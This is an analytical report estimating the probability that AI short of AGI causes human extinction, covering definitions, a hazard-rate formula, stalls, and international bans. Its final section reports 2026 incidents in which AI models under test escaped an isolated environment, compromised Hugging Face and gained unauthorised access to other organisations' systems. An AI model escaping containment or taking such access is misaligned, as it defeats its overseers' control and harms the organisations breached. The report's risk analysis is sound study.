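# The probability that AI causes human extinction without AGI ever being built

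## What the question asks, and how its probability is built up

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that otherwise requires human thought. Researchers have argued for more than two decades about whether these systems could cause human extinction. Most of that argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches humans at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks, and the danger that people would lose control of it. Researchers have paid less attention to AI weaker than AGI as a possible cause of extinction, although it already exists and may well stay in use even if AGI is never built.

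This report concerns the probability that humanity goes extinct before anyone builds AGI, and that the extinction would not have happened without AI. If a biological design tool helps to kill everyone ten years after AGI arrives, that case does not count, even if AGI had no part in it. The conditional probability of extinction given that AGI is never built is a different quantity, and it is about twenty times larger in the worked example below.

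### Where AGI begins

Non-AGI AI is any AI system short of AGI, from single-purpose tools to today's broad but uneven models. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses three categories from the researcher Seth Baum. Near-term AI already exists or has a clear path to deployment, long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, and mid-term AI falls between the two. Non-AGI AI includes both near-term and mid-term AI.

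The probability depends on how AGI is defined. A demanding definition raises the probability in two ways. AGI arrives later, so humanity spends more years with only weaker AI, and stronger, more dangerous systems count as non-AGI. A looser definition lowers the probability, and if it is loose enough that AGI already exists, the probability is zero.

Several people claimed in 2026 that AGI already exists. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes for large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they judge machines by the standard people apply to one another, which doesn't require mastering every field or avoiding all error. Their first tier of evidence is ordinary conversation, the second is olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving,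 and the third is revolutionary discovery. They hold that current models have passed the first two and that few humans reach the third. Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar settings, and that success on benchmarks, which developers can train their models for, is a poor substitute.

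The dispute over whether AGI exists intensified in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and no generally accepted test exists. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles in the standard set-up, and 99.9% in one that lets it keep its reasoning from step to step. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and does not claim that Astra meets that definition. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level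 AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), which implies that he does not think it exists yet.

Astra probably does not meet the definition based on economically relevant tasks. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports OpenAI's own figure of 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multistep business workflows. That score is hard to reconcile with human parity at almost all such tasks, but it is weak evidence without a human score on the same test. The dispute is also only about a label. If Chen and colleagues are right, the answer to the question as worded is zero, but nobody is any safer, because the same model could still help the same person make the same weapon.

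### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction means the death of every human. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) calls this a very high bar. A catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

Forecasters often use a looser definition of extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The extinction tournament* describes a 2022 contest between domain experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. In that contest, extinction meant a world population below 5,000, while catastrophe, a separate category, meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. A coherent forecast for the 5,000 threshold must be at least as high as one for literal extinction. The difference is the probability that some people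 survive, but fewer than 5,000.

Existential catastrophe is a broader category still, covering extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, such as a collapse without recovery or a lasting dystopia. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) propose reading "existential risk" primarily as extinction risk, since most of the AI debate is about extinction. That reading is unreliable for AI short of AGI, because the definition that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen adopt from the philosopher Toby Ord also covers technological stagnation. On some readings, giving up AGI forever would itself be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died. Survey and forecast figures also often mix the categories. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, groups extinction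 with declines in population and very low self-reported well-being, so a figure for that group is at best an upper bound on the probability of extinction alone.

### When AI counts as the cause

A non-AGI pathway is a causal chain from AI development to extinction that involves no AGI. In such a chain, AI itself can take the steps that kill people, without anyone having ordered them. Swoboda and colleagues note that scenarios of this kind typically assume AGI, but Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, think AI could conceivably lead to extinction without reaching human-level or fully general intelligence.

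In the non-AGI cases, AI is more often a tool that people use. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which Urbina and others used a system designed to find therapeutic molecules to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known. Someone would still have to make and release these agents.

AI may instead be only a risk factor, which does not itself kill everyone but makes another cause of extinction more likely or harder to survive. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead states to use weapons they otherwise would not have used. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI can work in the same way. An AI arms race could raise the chance of armed conflict between states and draw money and attention away from other dangers, even if no system malfunctions or falls into the wrong hands.

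Published figures differ in which of these roles they cover. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked different groups of researchers differently worded questions. One question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another was how likely human *inability to control* future advanced AI is to cause the same outcome, which excludes cases such as a terrorist using a system that follows his instructions. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the wording.

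A counterfactual test treats all the roles alike by measuring how much more likely extinction is than it would have been without AI. Suppose engineered pandemics would carry a yearly extinction risk of 2 in 100,000 without AI and 3 in 100,000 with it. AI then adds 1 in 100,000 a year. If every such pandemic involved AI in some way, counting all extinctions in which AI took part would give 3 in 100,000, three times the risk that AI adds. Critch and Krueger's looser criterion, that AI "plays a significant role", could give either figure.

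The test requires a comparison with a world without AI, which could mean a world that never had AI or one in which progress stopped in 2026. The first comparison measures what AI as a whole contributes to the risk, while the second measures only what further development adds, which will be smaller if today's systems are already dangerous. AI may also prevent extinctions, for instance by speeding up vaccine development, and a figure for the harm alone doesn't subtract this benefit. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen grant that AI could help against existential risks but deliberately don't assess the net effect.

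### Two routes into the event

There are two ways lesser AI could cause human extinction without AGI ever being built. In the first, humanity would eventually have built AGI, but extinction comes first. For example, a war over who will reach AGI could kill everyone before anyone reaches it. In the second, humanity makes a permanent stop, meaning that AI development halts before AGI and never resumes, and lesser AI later kills everyone. The stop could result from a ban, a technical dead end or loss of interest. A temporary halt belongs to the first route, because it only extends the time in which extinction could come before AGI.

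No history can follow both routes, so their probabilities add. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also adds probabilities this way, but it separates existential outcomes that follow a specified catastrophe from those that occur without one. The branches can be added even if their causes are not independent, and a branch can be dropped only by explicitly setting its probability to zero. The second point matters here because the permanent stop contributes most of the total probability, even though it looks far-fetched.

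### The formula and a worked example

Let *h* be the hazard rate of extinction through non-AGI AI, that is, the chance per year that it happens given that it has not happened yet. Let *a* be the yearly chance that somebody builds AGI, *q* the chance of a permanent stop, and *T* the number of years for which people remain exposed to lesser AI after the stop. With constant rates, a simplified formula for the probability is

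P = (1 − q) · h/(h + a) + q · (1 − e^(−hT))

The first term covers the case in which no permanent stop occurs, which has probability 1 − q. Each year, extinction has a chance *h* of happening first and AGI has a chance *a*, so the probability that extinction comes before AGI is h/(h + a). The second term covers the case in which a permanent stop rules out AGI but the extinction hazard remains. The chance of surviving *T* years of that hazard is e^(−hT), so the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−hT).

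With *h* = 0.001%, *a* = 5%, *q* = 5% and *T* = 1,000 years, AGI is 5,000 times as likely as extinction in any given year. The chance that extinction happens first is therefore 0.02%, and multiplying by 0.95 gives 0.019%. After a permanent stop, a risk of 0.001% a year adds up to 1% over a thousand years, and multiplying by 5% gives 0.05%. The total is about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,450, and nearly three quarters of it comes from the second term.

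These inputs are round numbers, not estimates. They show how the parts fit together, and the table changes them one at a time.

| Input changed | Extinction before AGI | Extinction after a permanent stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019% | 0.050% | 0.069% |
| h = 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.005% | 0.007% |
| h = 0.01% | 0.190% | 0.476% | 0.665% |
| a = 1% | 0.095% | 0.050% | 0.145% |
| a = 40% | 0.002% | 0.050% | 0.052% |
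| q = 0 | 0.020% | 0 | 0.020% |
| q = 20% | 0.016% | 0.199% | 0.215% |
| T = 100 | 0.019% | 0.005% | 0.024% |
| T = 10,000 | 0.019% | 0.476% | 0.495% |

As long as *hT* is small, the total is close to *h* multiplied by the number of years that humanity can expect to spend with AI but without AGI. In the example, that is 19 years from the first route (0.95 divided by 0.05) and 50 from the second (5% of 1,000), and 69 years at 0.001% a year gives about 0.07%. Multiplying the hazard by ten therefore multiplies the total by about ten. The date of AGI matters much less than one might expect. A 40% yearly chance of AGI means an average wait of two and a half years, roughly what Hassabis expects, but it reduces the total by only a quarter, because the 50 years from the second route stay the same. Those 50 years are the product of *q* and *T*, so raising both together has a large effect, and at 20%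 and 10,000 years the total is 1.9%.

In the example, a stricter definition of AGI would raise the total from 0.07% to 0.29% if it cut *a* to 1% and doubled *h* because stronger systems would count as non-AGI. If a permanent stop counted as an existential catastrophe, the answer would be at least 5%, about seventy times the figure for extinction. With the original definition, AGI is never built in only about 5% of cases, so the probability of extinction through AI given that AGI is never built is about 1.4%.

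### What constant rates leave out

The formula leaves out several ways the hazard can change. Before AGI, the hazard presumably rises as systems improve, and the same progress brings AGI closer, so *h* and *a* rise together. After a permanent stop, it depends on why development stopped. A ban that also removed existing systems would lower it, whereas a technical dead end would leave those systems widely available, with time for defences to improve but also for more people to learn how to misuse the systems. A disaster that killed many people but not everyone could raise *q* by ending AI research and also raise *h* by leaving the survivors more vulnerable.

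The question also draws a sharp line between a permanent stop and a delay, though the two may not be so distinct in practice. If a ban has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of breaking down and letting AGI be built, the chance that extinction comes first is 0.99%, almost exactly the figure for a thousand years after a permanent stop. The risk therefore depends on how long the exposure lasts, and hardly at all on whether the stop is permanent. A reader who doubts that anyone could hold back AGI for a thousand years while keeping lesser AI in use should choose a much smaller *T*.

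Other causes of extinction are also missing, but natural ones make little difference. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and others, based on the survival record of the genus *Homo*, that puts the natural risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, and also cites Baum's caution that this neglects how natural threats might interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. Over a thousand years, the estimate implies a risk of at most about 0.1%. The *h* in the example is small, but it is nearly nine times the estimated annual limit for all natural causes combined.

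No survival record can give the value of *h* itself. ÓhÉigeartaigh names three obstacles to robust probabilities in this field: events so rare that there is little evidence, developments without precedent, and scenarios in which several risks interact. The last two fully apply to non-AGI AI. *h* should therefore be given as a distribution of values, which over long periods can produce a different total from its average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that non-AGI AI cannot cause extinction at all and a 10% chance that the hazard is 0.01% a year. The average is still 0.001% a year, and over a thousand years, using the distribution instead of the average barely changes the total. Over a million years, a constant 0.001% would make extinction after a permanent stop almost certain and raise the total to 5%, while the distribution would give about 0.5%, because it includes a 90% chance that the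 hazard is zero.

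## If AI progress stalls or people lose interest

AI development could end before AGI without anyone banning it. Researchers might reach a technical or economic limit, or the people who fund and use AI might lose interest in advancing it. In the worked example above, most of the total risk came from the long exposure after a permanent stop. The risk here therefore depends on whether a stall or loss of interest could last for centuries, and on which AI systems people would keep using in the meantime.

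*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, treats a "technical plateau" as one of four ways humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years. In a plateau, as they define it, AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, either by going rogue or by helping a terrorist group. A stall short of AGI does not guarantee this, because a system well below human ability in most work could still be good enough at biology to help someone build a weapon.

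### What could stop progress

Many doubts about reaching AGI concern current methods. Developers have improved today's leading systems, large language models, mainly by scaling, which means training bigger models on more data with more computing power. Cappelen and colleagues report the view that scaling cannot produce planning ability, so AGI would need a fundamentally new design. Wiblin (2026) recounts that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, convinced many people in early 2025 that AGI was close. By the second half of the year, forecasts put it further away than they had before those models appeared.

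Measured progress was steadier than opinion. METR, a group that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled human would take. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. By May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasting group AI Futures judges that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. This doesn't prove that current methods lead to AGI, because scores can rise for years on tasks that don't require an ability AGI needs and those methods lack. But if progress had stalled, these measures should have flattened, and they haven't.

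Data could become a limit sooner. Human-written text is finite, and Cappelen and colleagues cite work by Shumailov and others to support the worry that models learn badly from other models' text. Developers have partly reduced this problem with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. The method is easiest to use where a computer can check the result. Ted Sanders of OpenAI made this point in a forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, which he co-wrote. The program AlphaZero could learn the board game Go quickly because a computer can simulate and score the game. Self-driving cars need fleets on real roads and human supervisors, and they have learned to drive more slowly than teenagers do.

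A stall caused by lack of data would therefore probably be uneven. AI might become excellent at programming, mathematics and parts of molecular design, but stay poor at work such as running a company, where feedback is slow and expensive. Dangerous technical skills could then keep improving while AGI stayed out of reach.

Chips and power have not run short so far. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cites a finding by the research institute Epoch AI that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. That rate can't last long, because over five years it would multiply capacity by about 380. Even if the price of computing halved every two years, spending would have to rise about 67-fold, from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions, a large part of the world economy. Factories and power stations also take years to build. Some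 slowdown by the early 2030s is hard to avoid unless AI speeds up economic growth, and a crash in AI investment could bring it forward. Even during a slowdown, firms would still buy chips, though fewer of them, and researchers would still look for ways to do more with each one.

A war could suddenly cut the supply of advanced chips, because factories in Taiwan make most of them and other countries would need years to replace those factories. Existing data centres would keep running in the meantime, and governments at war might spend more on AI. One participant in the forum discussion gave a roughly 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AI by 2043 *more* likely. A war that left industrial civilisation standing seems unlikely to delay AI by more than a few decades.

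### The 0.4% estimate

The estimate Sanders defended there comes from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an essay he and Ari Allyn-Feuer entered in a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy. They ask when AI will do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This standard is stricter than this report's definition of AGI because it includes physical work and limits the cost. They list ten steps, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiply the probabilities.

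| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI exist | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
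| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

None of these probabilities looks extreme except the 16% for running costs. The geometric mean of all ten is 58%, and ten steps at 58% each give a total of 0.4%. Ten steps at 80% would give 11%, and ten at 90% would give 35%. Being slightly too pessimistic about every step therefore makes the total far too low.

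Multiplying the probabilities is valid if every step is necessary and each probability takes the earlier successes into account. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed the first condition, arguing that the steps can make up for one another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, for example, and a cleverer AI can manage with cruder robots. He compared the method to calculating a 1 in 32 chance that the sum of five random quantities will exceed its average, on the assumption that each quantity must exceed its own average. The right answer is one half, because a high value for one quantity can offset a low value for another.

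Sanders replied that the probabilities are conditional. The 46% for chips and power, for instance, already allows for the investment that progress towards AGI would attract, and he would put it much lower without that progress. Christiano answered that conditioning doesn't help if a step isn't necessary. He seems to be right, because knowing that four of the five quantities are above average doesn't make the fifth necessary.

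Other participants doubted the second condition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe depression at about 0.5% a year, or 10% over twenty years. A commenter objected that the ordinary risk of depression would hardly apply in a world where AI was close to automating all work. He also noted that wars and depressions can help AGI development as well as hurt it, but the list gives them their own steps only for the harm. Another commenter cited what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which almost any outcome can be made to look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. A participant defended the method by pointing out that businesses forecast sales from the share of customers who get through each stage, and do better than by guessing the total. That is true, but customers have to get through every stage to buy something, whereas AI developers who miss a target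 for chips may still build AGI with better software.

More than three years later, several steps look easier than they did. The growth in computing capacity is directly relevant to the 46%. Sanders had argued in the forum discussion that even human-level AI at human cost might not speed up research much at first, because companies could already hire millions of clever people and chose not to. He saw the limit as their willingness to spend, and companies have since become willing to spend vastly more. The results on unfamiliar puzzles described in the previous section make the 60% for algorithms look low, though they aren't conclusive. On cost, 80,000 Hours also lists an analysis by Anders Cairns Woodruff, with the conclusion in its title that AI's improvements "haven't come from it getting less affordable".

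AI is still weak at learning from slow, real-world feedback. Driverless taxis, the example Sanders used, now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so they proved slow to develop rather than impossible. Robots lag furthest behind. Sanders observed that many people would operate robots remotely for a dollar an hour but almost nobody hires them, which suggests that the problem is the robots' hardware as well as their software. Robots hardly matter for AGI as this report defines it, and dropping that step raises the result from 0.4% to 0.7%. No war, pandemic or depression has derailed AI since 2023, but three quiet years out of twenty are weak evidence. If the risk of a derailing war is spread evenly over the period, those years raise the chance of avoiding one from 70% to 74%.

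The product rises to about 6%, some fourteen times the original, if one drops the condition about robots, uses 74% for war, and raises the probabilities for algorithms to 90%, running costs to 50% and chips to 80%. The last three figures are guesses, and Christiano's objection would still apply to the result.

The 0.4% estimate is weak evidence about whether AGI will ever arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100. When pressed, Sanders offered 3% by 2053 "without much thought", and he considers AGI by 2043 much more likely than transformative AGI by then. Going from 0.4% in 2043 to 41% in 2100 implies a chance of about 0.9% a year. A yearly chance that low only about doubles the risk in the worked example, so accepting the whole estimate changes little unless the delay lasts many centuries.

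### Technologies that people gave up

People have lost interest in AI before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that the field had delivered little of what it had promised. Britain cut its funding sharply, and American military funders cut back at about the same time. This "AI winter" lasted until around 1980, when companies began to buy expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. The market for the special computers that ran many of these programs collapsed in 1987, and another winter lasted into the 1990s. Each time, funding returned within about a decade. Research never stopped. A few people kept working on neural networks, the technique behind today's models, through long periods when it was out of fashion. Its use grew quickly from 2012, once graphics chips had made enough computing power affordable.

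Crewed Moon landings have been interrupted for much longer. The United States had won its race with the Soviet Union and did not want to pay for more. NASA cancelled the last planned missions in 1970, and nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972, almost 54 years ago. Governments plan to send people back, but so far only machines have landed there since.

Airships stopped carrying long-distance passengers in 1937, after the *Hindenburg* burned in New Jersey, and have not done so again in the 89 years since. The accident ended the service quickly, but aeroplanes were about to take over the Atlantic routes anyway. A German company has flown sightseeing passengers in small modern airships since 2001.

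Supersonic passenger flight lasted from 1976 to 2003. Concorde burned a great deal of fuel, it was too loud to fly at full speed over most land, and few people could afford a ticket. A fatal crash in 2000 and the fall in air travel after September 2001 led to its retirement. No supersonic airliner has carried passengers since, although the American company Boom flew a supersonic test aircraft in 2025 and wants to build a supersonic airliner.

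The slowdown in nuclear building was only partial. Rising costs and weaker demand for electricity had already reduced American orders by 1979, when Three Mile Island turned more of the public against reactors. Chernobyl did the same in Europe in 1986. For about three decades American companies started almost no new plants. They finished two reactors in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, and by then China had built dozens.

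AI Impacts, a research group, collects cases like these in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. It lists airships and the AI winters as plausible cases but has not investigated them. It has investigated nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. For nuclear power, it dates the resistance to 1964 in the United States, 1987 in Italy and 2011 in Germany, and it values what countries gave up at $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year. All three investigated cases belong to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where concern about harm to others outweighed the incentive to go ahead. AI Impacts' *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* identifies social attitudes and regulation as a strong determinant of whether anyone pursues a technology. Because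 the group chose these cases for the objections people raised, they can't show how often people lose interest in something valuable. Among the examples above, the long halts without much public opposition all involve a product that few buyers wanted at its price.

### Whether a halt could last for centuries

None of these halts has yet lasted a hundred years. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because powered flight is barely older than that and nuclear energy is younger, so there has been little or no time for a longer halt. The reasons for the halts matter more than their length. A Moon landing in 2026 still needs an enormous rocket and government funding, whereas a computer program that was too expensive to train in one decade may be cheap to train in the next. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $1 million in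 twenty years. Thousands of universities and companies could then try it, and the halt would last only if all of them stayed uninterested.

This argument fails if the price stops falling, as it would under a limit on chips. It is also weaker if AGI needs a single huge project. Sanders at one point considered a range of 3 × 10^30 to 3 × 10^35 arithmetic operations for training an early AGI. The top of that range is 100,000 times the bottom. Closing that gap would take nearly ten years even at today's seven-month doubling time, and could take centuries if growth were slow. AGI would then resemble the Moon programme, in that only a few governments could pursue it and they could neglect it for a long time.

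People might also lose interest in generality specifically. If systems with uneven abilities did all the work that customers would pay for, a company might see no profit in closing the remaining gaps. But almost any remaining gap is a task that some employer still pays people to do, so companies could usually make money by closing it. A permanent loss of interest would probably require a change in values, such as a taboo against general AI, and enforcing that taboo would involve bans.

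It is also hard to defend the claim that a technical barrier will block AGI permanently. The human brain does everything that AGI would have to do, on about 20 watts, so no law of nature forbids a physical system with these abilities. Cappelen and colleagues discuss the objection that intelligence may not be a single quantity, but this challenges the idea of superintelligence without ruling out AI that matches people task by task. They grant that data shortages and flaws in current designs may hold AI back, but add that such limits may matter more over the next few decades than over millennia. Large language models went from a research curiosity in 2018 to the centre of the industry in about five years. A successor could take much longer to find, but it seems unlikely to take a thousand years.

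A writer who signs as H.F. described on the Effective Altruism Forum a world where people live without AGI for more than 10,000 years. The scenario also requires that narrow AI either never gets much beyond its present level or is restricted, and that nobody greatly extends human life or uploads a mind. In January 2024, H.F. added a note saying that permanently stalling technological progress no longer seemed realistic. One person's change of mind is weak evidence, but the conditions show that other technologies would have to stall along with AGI.

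Centuries could also pass without AGI simply because it is hard to build. Sanders expects AGI to become less likely in any given year the longer it fails to appear, because the failure suggests that some ingredient is missing and hard to find. The worked example ignores this by keeping the yearly chance at 5%. Suppose the chance after *t* years without AGI is instead 1/(20 + *t*), so that it starts at 5% and falls to 2.5% after 20 years and 1% after 80. The chance that AGI still doesn't exist after *t* years is then 20/(20 + *t*), which is 9% after two centuries and 2% after ten centuries. With a constant 5%, it would be less than 1 in 20,000 after two centuries.

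Over the first thousand years, the falling rate gives an average of 79 years with AI but without AGI, compared with 20 at the constant rate. In the worked example, a 5% chance of a permanent stop raised the average to 69 years. Being unsure how hard AGI is to build can therefore produce just as long an exposure, even without an identifiable permanent barrier. The curve is only an illustration, and it puts the probability of very long delays on the high side, because it treats each year of failure as equally informative regardless of how much research people did.

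### What stays in use

If AI development halted, existing models would remain available. Developers have published the weights of many of them, which are the learned numbers needed to run a model. People can copy these files for almost nothing, adapt them to new purposes and remove their safeguards, and no company can recall them. AI could also keep spreading without better models, because engineers can compress a model to run on a smaller machine or train a small model to imitate a large one. Firms that could no longer compete by building stronger systems would have a strong reason to compete on price.

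The cause of the halt would affect how quickly this happens. After an investment crash, chips bought for training would be sold off cheaply, much as cheap fibre-optic cable was left over when the telecommunications boom ended in 2001. A shortage of data would leave the hardware industry intact. If a war destroyed the chip factories, access to AI might shrink for some years as machines wore out, but the model weights would survive on ordinary disks. Loss of interest is the mildest case, since people would presumably use AI less, though a disaster would still require only one group with a downloaded model and a reason to misuse it.

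How the hazard changes after a halt depends partly on whether attackers or defenders make better use of the time. Defenders could study a fixed set of models, which they can't easily do while new ones appear every few months. Meanwhile the tools around the models would continue to improve, which could make users more dangerous even if the models stayed the same. Sanders guesses, without claiming evidence, that small software teams can build far more today than they could thirty years ago, partly because of free code libraries. Better laboratory equipment, and better software for linking a model to it, would presumably also let small teams do more. The drug-discovery system that Urbina and others turned to chemical weapons was much weaker than the models of 2026.

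## If advanced AI is banned

A ban could stop AI development while progress was still cheap and profitable, when few developers would otherwise stop. Governments would have to decide what to prohibit and how to catch violators. Their choices would affect the risk of extinction from AI short of AGI, because they determine which systems stay legal and how long the world goes without AGI. Enforcing the ban could also start a war.

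### What a ban would prohibit

Cappelen and colleagues use the term "cultural plateau" for a ban that keeps AI too weak to destroy humanity. The mildest version they consider permits current systems and forbids AGI, but they worry the line between the two would be fuzzy. A stricter version forbids all machine learning, on the theory that the danger comes from the optimisation algorithms that machine learning always uses. The strictest outlaws artificial computation, including programming languages. Governments could also restrict hardware, either by monitoring the scarce chips used to train large models or by banning production of those chips.

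It can be unclear which AI systems a ban covers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 US bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. AI that only matches human performance is AGI, so the bill would ban AGI too, despite its name. Anyone who thinks AGI already exists could argue that the bill would ban models already on sale.

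In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) mostly avoid this problem by limiting computation. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so their draft treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10^22 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Above 10^24, training would be illegal without a special exemption. This limit is below what developers had already reached, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 ×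 10^24 operations. People could keep using older models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

A limit on computation alone would not stay effective for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability each year to a third of the previous year's number. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would need fewer than 10^24 in a little over four years, and fewer than 10^22 in about eight and a half. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into better AI chips. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a moratorium modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

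The physicist Anthony Aguirre would leave much more AI legal than MIRI's treaty would. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his long essay, describes full AGI as "outside the Gates", and he wants to keep those gates closed while developers go on building narrower tools. He would ban systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, but a system with only one or two of these could stay legal under safety rules. He proposes a training cap of 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's. MIRI's treaty would hold general AI near its 2025 level, whereas Aguirre's plan would let an AI for biology or programming become far stronger than any today.

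### How states would check

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a handful of factories. Under MIRI's draft, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips and move it to a declared site. That much hardware cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would monitor how owners used the chips. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

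Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A cheat with one small undeclared cluster could therefore make little progress, but someone who secretly linked a hundred such clusters could reach 10^24 operations in a week. Inspectors would have to find hidden chips and stop people from combining small, legal clusters.

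Research is harder to monitor than hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, whom governments could plausibly track through interviews, employment records and embedded auditors. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers, who could expose a secret project that satellites would miss. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed.

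The draft is also weak because either the United States or China could block a surprise inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. Such an inspection would need the consensus of an executive council whose first members are those two countries. If one blocked an inspection, the other would have to rely on its intelligence agencies, which the draft expects both countries to use for their own verification.

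### Why governments might or might not agree

Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to a ban. People disagree about whether AI threatens humanity. Governments and companies are tempted by what it can do for them, and the temptation grows as people build AI into their work and private lives. Even if everyone accepted the danger, developers would still race, because each gains from its own progress while the whole world bears the risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

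Cappelen and colleagues also describe three ways to overcome these obstacles. After long public debate, governments might conclude that advanced AI is too dangerous, much as people came to reject chattel slavery. Leaders might also ban it to protect their own power. AI systems might even persuade humanity to stop, perhaps because they do not want more capable successors. A fourth route is an accident that convinces people of the danger and gives governments an obvious point on which to agree.

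Only some accidents would lead to a ban. A small accident is likely to happen but unlikely to cause a ban, while a huge one is likely to cause a ban but unlikely to happen. AI must also clearly be the cause, and people must not believe a simple change to the system would have prevented the harm. Cappelen and colleagues point out that air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars more than a million, yet neither has led to a ban. Near-accidents or faked accidents might also be enough.

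### The test of 2026

The accident route had its first serious test in 2026. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes how OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Claude models made by Anthropic gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and a Meta model hacked another company. AI plainly caused each incident, but nobody died, and several happened in test environments that should not have been connected to the internet. It was therefore easy to conclude that developers should improve test security rather than stop.

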